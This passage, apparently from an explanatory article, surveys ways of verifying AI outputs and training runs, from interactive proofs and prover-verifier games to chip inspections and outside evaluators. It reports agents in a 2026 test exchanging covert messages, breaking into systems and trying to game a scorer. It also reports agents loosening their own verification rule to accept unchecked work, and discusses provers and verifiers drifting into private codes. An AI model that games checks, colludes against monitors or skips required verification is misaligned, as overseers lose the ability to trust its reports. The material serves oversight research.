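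Honest disagreement causes a different problem, because the protocol treats the judge as a fixed function and rejects after a single mismatch. If the lawyer's answers differ from a careful prediction 2 percent of the time, an honest prover would pass all 460 checks only about once in 11,000 attempts. The verifier would have to allow some mismatches and make more checks to tell honest disagreement from fraud.

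Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols, and they leave it to future work to find out which realistic tasks are robust. For now, random re-checks look suitable for an overall score. If one bad clause could ruin a contract, debate has a better chance of finding it, provided the opponent is able and willing to look for it.

### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust task. The judge digitally signs each question and answer. The prover includes the signed answers in its proof, and the verifier checks the signatures with the judge's public key instead of asking the judge again. This works for every computation that consults an oracle, as long as the prover can't find two inputs with the same hash.

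The method also protects confidential data. Suppose an AI system designs a drug, and a possible business partner wants evidence that it is safe. A partner who sends the molecule to a laboratory can learn its structure, which is the designer's trade secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, no protocol can keep such data hidden for every computation, even if the verifier can run for longer than the original computation did. Debate without signatures has the same limit. With signatures, the designer can prove that the molecule passed a laboratory test without revealing what it is.

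But signatures don't reduce the judge's work. The prover needs a signed answer to every question, so the client in the contract example would still have to pay for 10,000 judgements. The method makes more sense when somebody has to make each judgement anyway, as with a laboratory test. Relying on signatures also gives the prover another person to bribe. A lawyer who signs false answers, or hands over the signing key, lets the prover produce a valid proof of a false result.

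### Models that prove their answers

If a program can check a task's answers, a developer can train a model to supply evidence with each answer. In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which prove each answer to a fixed verifier through an interactive proof.

Suppose a client asks for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The model answers 53 and adds that 53 = 212 - 159. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

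Training affects only how often the model succeeds. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm with a soundness proof, so a badly trained model may fail to prove a correct answer, but it can't prove a wrong one. But somebody has to know an interactive proof for the task beforehand, and nobody has one for good contract drafting.

### Verifiers that learn from a cheating prover

For tasks without a known proof system, developers can train the verifier too. Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 and found that the rules of the game, such as who moves first, affect whether the prover and verifier learn a useful protocol. Their experiments used toy problems.

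In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried the idea at OpenAI on school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. One large model plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a small verifier model, and as the sneaky prover, for wrong solutions that do. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds, and then train the prover against it. A program can tell which solutions are correct because the final answers are known.

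The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new sneaky provers, trained separately for up to 8,000 steps. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some attacks fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power until the fifth round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth.

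The training also helped people check solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave human checkers 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and confusing, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

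*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other, the translator, turns that solution into something the verifier can check. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. It is given the correct answer so that it knows what to avoid without having to solve the problem.

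The guarantee is much weaker than in cryptography. Kirchner and colleagues tested soundness only against provers of the same family, with limited training. The method also requires known answers during training, and they tested it on one easy set of problems. To train a checker for contract clauses this way, a client would first have to pay a lawyer to label many examples.

### Conversations between trained models

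In these games, the prover sends one solution and the verifier scores it. In 2024 Hammond and Adam-Day studied neural interactive proofs, in which trained models exchange several messages. Their framework includes earlier prover-verifier games as special cases. One of their test problems is to decide whether two networks are identical except for the names of their nodes.

In a classic interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that two networks differ. The verifier secretly picks one of them, renames its points at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, so repeated rounds expose it. A trained verifier has to discover questions like this by itself, and unlike in the classic proof, no theorem guarantees that a cheating prover will fail.

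*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies the prover-verifier structure to expert questions, using two ordinary language models with no special training. The verifier's verdict determines whether the system reports the answer or withholds it.

A person can also be the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who keeps private notes and chooses questions, possibly at random, after seeing the model's claims. Asking the model for a computation is useful only if the person has some way to check the result. A client who knows nothing about contract law can therefore ask many questions without learning whether a clause is sound.

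### How training can reward a private code

When developers train a prover and a verifier together, the two can learn to rely on a signal that has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose the helpful prover gets 90 percent of its solutions right and the sneaky prover gets 5 percent right. If the two write in different styles, a verifier that judges only by style will be correct 92.5 percent of the time without checking any mathematics. Training then rewards the verifier for relying on style and the helpful prover for making its style easier to recognise, for example by including the same phrase in every solution.

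The prover and verifier can develop a code, such as a phrase the verifier learns to accept, without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earns them reward. The sneaky prover, which is trained to argue for wrong answers, is supposed to prevent this because it can learn to copy the phrase. If developers leave it out and reward both models whenever the verifier accepts, nothing in the training discourages such a code.

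The evidence that this happens is indirect. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put the assigned role first, giving the sneaky prover a fixed penalty for any correct solution, however convincing. Under this reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky provers may have settled into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without learning the mathematics. A reward that put convincing the verifier first worked better, perhaps because it pushed the sneaky prover to imitate the helpful one.

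A verifier's high score on solutions from the prover it trained with is weak evidence that it is accurate. A client could instead test the verifier on wrong solutions from an unrelated model and on reworded correct ones. If its verdicts change with the wording, it is probably relying on style.

### Two copies of one model

Companies often use the same model to do a job and to check it. The copy that does the checking may repeat nearly all of the original's mistakes, as verifiers that share a faulty library do.

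The prover-verifier experiments offer some evidence that models are poor at checking models similar to themselves. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become more robust over the training rounds. They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they also say that poorly chosen training settings could explain the result.

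Models can also cooperate against a check. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI used a software repository to exchange messages. Together they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that couldn't be solved. This is evidence that provers can cooperate with each other, but not that they can collude with a verifier, because the agents attacked the scorer rather than getting it to cooperate.

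Luo and colleagues studied a more direct case, in which two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with public weights, check each other. In each of ten episodes, each copy completes a task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. The logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, so under the rule they should reject every time.

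After each verdict, the agents learn whether it matched the truth. Because the other agent's work is correct 87 percent of the time, an agent that follows the rule by rejecting is usually told it was wrong. A matching verdict earns 10 points, so accepting blindly averages 8.7 points and rejecting averages 1.3. The agents also keep notes between episodes, and many wrote themselves a looser version of the rule. Both agents accepted without the log in 65 percent of episodes. In an earlier study of ten models by Shi and colleagues, this kind of acceptance appeared in 93.6 percent of runs.

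This is close to the verifier's dilemma. The more reliable the other agent is, the less an agent gains by insisting on evidence. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if it matches the truth and loses 1 if it doesn't, and accepting wrong work carries an extra penalty λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, blind acceptance stops paying only when:

λ ≥ (4p - 2)/(1 - p)

At 87 percent the penalty has to be about 11 points, and at 99 percent it has to be 196.

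Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model to follow the evidence rule instead of raising the penalty. An agent loses a point for accepting without the log, even if the work is correct, and loses nothing for rejecting without it. Once the log has arrived, a correct verdict earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1 percent of episodes, down from 65 percent, and they solved their own tasks about as well as before. The trained model also kept to the rule when its partner was an untrained copy that accepted work without the log.

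The agents here had no bribe or secret plan, and most of the work they approved without proper checking was correct. The pressure came from the feedback, which would affect two different models in the same way, so the results don't show that copies of one model collude more than different models do.

The new reward also depends on a program that confirms the log arrived but can't detect whether the agent read it. An agent that received every log and accepted without reading them would still be right 87 percent of the time.

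## Showing an outside inspector how a model was trained

An AI developer may need to convince a regulator that it trained a model within a legal limit on computing power, or convince a rival state that it kept to a treaty. The developer is then the prover, and the inspector is the verifier. In the fine-tuning example, the client supplied the data, chose the base model and could hold back the fee until it had checked the result. An inspector has none of these advantages, because the developer owns the machines, picks the data, keeps the weights secret and isn't waiting for a payment.

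Deposits are also less useful, because the developer may gain far more by breaking a rule than any deposit would cover. If a state cheats to gain a military advantage, there may be nobody who can collect a penalty.

The developer can cheat either by misdescribing the training run it declares or by describing that run honestly and hiding another. Most technical work deals with the first kind of cheating.

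### Linking chips to training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that connects each chip to a record of what it trained. The record, called a training transcript, contains the data in order, the training settings and a series of checkpoints. The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it. The developer can't swap in innocent weights beforehand because it doesn't know when this will happen.
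2. The inspector picks chips at random from a registry of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes.
3. For each hash, the developer provides a hashed transcript of the run that produced those weights.
4. The developer loads the real transcript onto a cluster of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster compares the transcript with the hashes, re-runs a few segments, and tests whether the data, settings and model comply with the rule. The inspector learns the outcome without seeing the data or weights.

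One incriminating snapshot is enough, so the inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. The table shows how many inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching a developer that owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model with twice the permitted computation. The first row applies Shavit's formula to the fine-tuning run, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour.

| Permitted computation | H100s needed to use it up in a year | Inspections per year |
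|---|---|---|
| The 80,000-dollar fine-tuning run | 3 | about 80,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM (2022) | 82 | 2,980 |
| About 10^25 operations | 314 | 771 |
| About 10^26 operations | 4,030 | 60 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Sampling from all the world's chips would also catch companies that collude by each lending a few chips to a shared run.

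Nobody has built this design. The chips need software that their owner can't replace, and a chipmaker that colludes with the developer could include a hidden way to turn the snapshots off. The developer might also forge the transcript by adapting the genuine one, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit leaves a reliable test for such forgeries as an open problem.

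### Testing whether the model learned from the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a full solution to this problem a proof-of-training-data and develop some partial tests. In the simplest forgery, the developer claims that the finished weights were the random starting point. To rule this out, the inspector requires a random seed computed from a hash of the whole dataset and a short number the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the dataset changes both. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore can't easily find another that would produce the same model under this rule.

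The main test relies on a model temporarily doing better on text it has just trained on. The verifier measures the model's error on a sample of the data from one segment of the run and compares it with the error on text the developer left out of training. In an honest run, the model's advantage on the training text is usually greatest at the checkpoint just after that segment, then fades. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. The verifier can test every checkpoint with 1 percent of the data and re-run only the suspicious segments.

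The verifier can use the same measurements to limit how much declared data the developer could have skipped. Suppose the verifier looks at the tenth of the left-out text on which the model improved least. Skipped examples should behave like left-out text, so the model should improve that little on about a tenth of them. If it improved that little on only 4 percent of all the declared examples, the developer can have skipped at most about 40 percent of them.

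The researchers tried four forgeries on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps:

| Forgery | How the verifier can detect it |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the later model shows no trace of the earlier data |
| Hide the jump with invented checkpoints | The error curve can look normal, but the checkpoints fail the memory test |
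| Train on extra, undeclared data | The weights change unusually much, and a re-run gives a different result |
| Skip some of the declared data | Too many examples look like left-out text, even when only 5 percent are missing |

The memory test can't find undeclared data by itself, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. A developer that adds a little data to a few segments will probably escape detection, and so will an employee who poisons a single batch. The developer could also replace some declared data with hidden data, so that the weights change by a normal amount. Then the verifier has to rely on noticing that some of the declared data wasn't used.

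The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run, not counting re-runs. Choi and colleagues also measured the memory effect in published models with up to 1 billion parameters and found it was clearer in larger models. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data isn't known in advance. The verifier also sees the weights and data unless it works inside a trusted cluster like Shavit's.

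### Proving the run without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the weights and data secret, but proving every step of a large run would take far too much computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes narrower proofs, which show only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation they require doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this approach to language models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which first proves that committed weights came from training on committed data and then lets auditors ask further questions.

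A test score may be enough to enforce a rule about what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much computation or which data produced the model. A developer that wants a low score could also train the model to fail the test.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to check the training run itself. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of a training step. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full step on them as described.

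During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device installed by the auditor hashes the traffic between servers, because otherwise the developer could commit to results for a run that never happened. Before training, the auditor commits to a random seed that determines which steps to check, and reveals it only after the developer's record is complete. The developer then re-runs those steps and proves that the committed results follow from one another and match the recorded traffic.

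Most earlier systems check an integer version of the computation, but this one would check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Freivalds' test does not work here, because A(Br) and Cr round differently even if the product is correct. The proof instead recomputes 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^-20.

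For a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 percent. Proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They suggest a mix of checks costing about $326,000, but only ten of those checks cover a full step. If 1 percent of the steps are false, checking a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about four times in 100,000. But proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, and a single poisoned batch would probably still go undetected.

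Most of these figures are estimates. The researchers measured only the slowdown from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which was 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward half of a training step in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, though both are increasingly important in frontier AI.

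### Runs that nobody declared

Suppose a developer trains its declared model on 1,000 H100s and proves every step, but secretly trains a second model on 1,000 more in another building. The proof for the first model would be identical if the second didn't exist, so no test of that proof can reveal the second run. Shavit similarly points out that a company that published its transcripts wouldn't prove that it hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

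The zero-knowledge proposal lets the developer prove that its total computation stays below a declared limit, but the total includes only committed steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe ways to catch a developer that declares less training than it did. If it trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use examples missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding one. If it ran extra steps, the network device would count more exchanges between servers than the record allows. But the device can't detect traffic between GPUs inside one server, or anything in a building where it isn't installed.

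To rule out a hidden run, the inspector has to account for all of the developer's computing capacity. In a 30-day month, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 GPU-hours. If the declared jobs used 500,000, the developer could have done the 80,000-dollar fine-tuning run eight times in the remaining 220,000. The inspector needs a complete list of chips and evidence of what each one did, including those the developer says were idle or serving customers.

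Shavit would start the list of chips at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would trace each chip from the factory to its owner and record later sales. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by then, many without the necessary security features. The chips' built-in software also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and the inspector could rule out hidden training runs only on the rest.

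A timed challenge could show that a listed chip is idle. The inspector has the chip fill its memory with a table that takes much longer to compute than to read, then sends a random question whose answer depends on the whole table and is due within a short deadline. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds. If the owner were using half of that memory for a secret job, fetching the missing 40 gigabytes from the server's main memory would take more than half a second. Frequent questions would also leave the chip little time for other work.

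The theory behind these challenges is still rough, and nobody has shown that they work on real hardware. The owner could store part of the table on a neighbouring chip, so the inspector would have to test all the chips together. Allowing approved work, such as serving an older model, is much harder. One theoretical method scrambles the approved program so that the owner can't use its memory for anything else, but the cryptography would add enormous overhead. It might be simpler for technicians from both states to install the approved software together and keep control of the machines.

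### Who appoints and pays the inspector

No treaty or law has yet created such an inspection system. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. At the end of that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the companies' safety practices.

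Anthropic has since given this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in a lower tier have less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

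OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

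These arrangements give evaluators access but are not verification games. The published terms don't require the company to commit to a complete record before evaluators choose what to examine, and they give no probability of catching a false claim. Without the architecture, METR can't independently re-run a training step. But evaluators inside a company can investigate questions that a proof doesn't cover, such as why a model misbehaved. They might also hear about an undeclared run from an employee, which is one reason to support METR's proposal that developers allow private staff interviews.

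The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a standard that bars evaluators from owning shares in the developer or taking funding from it. Accenture's contract wouldn't meet it.

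Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators a fee, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back would still have a reason to avoid offending the company. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a system that included random assignment and payment from a central pool. Neither company has announced plans for random assignment or a central pool.
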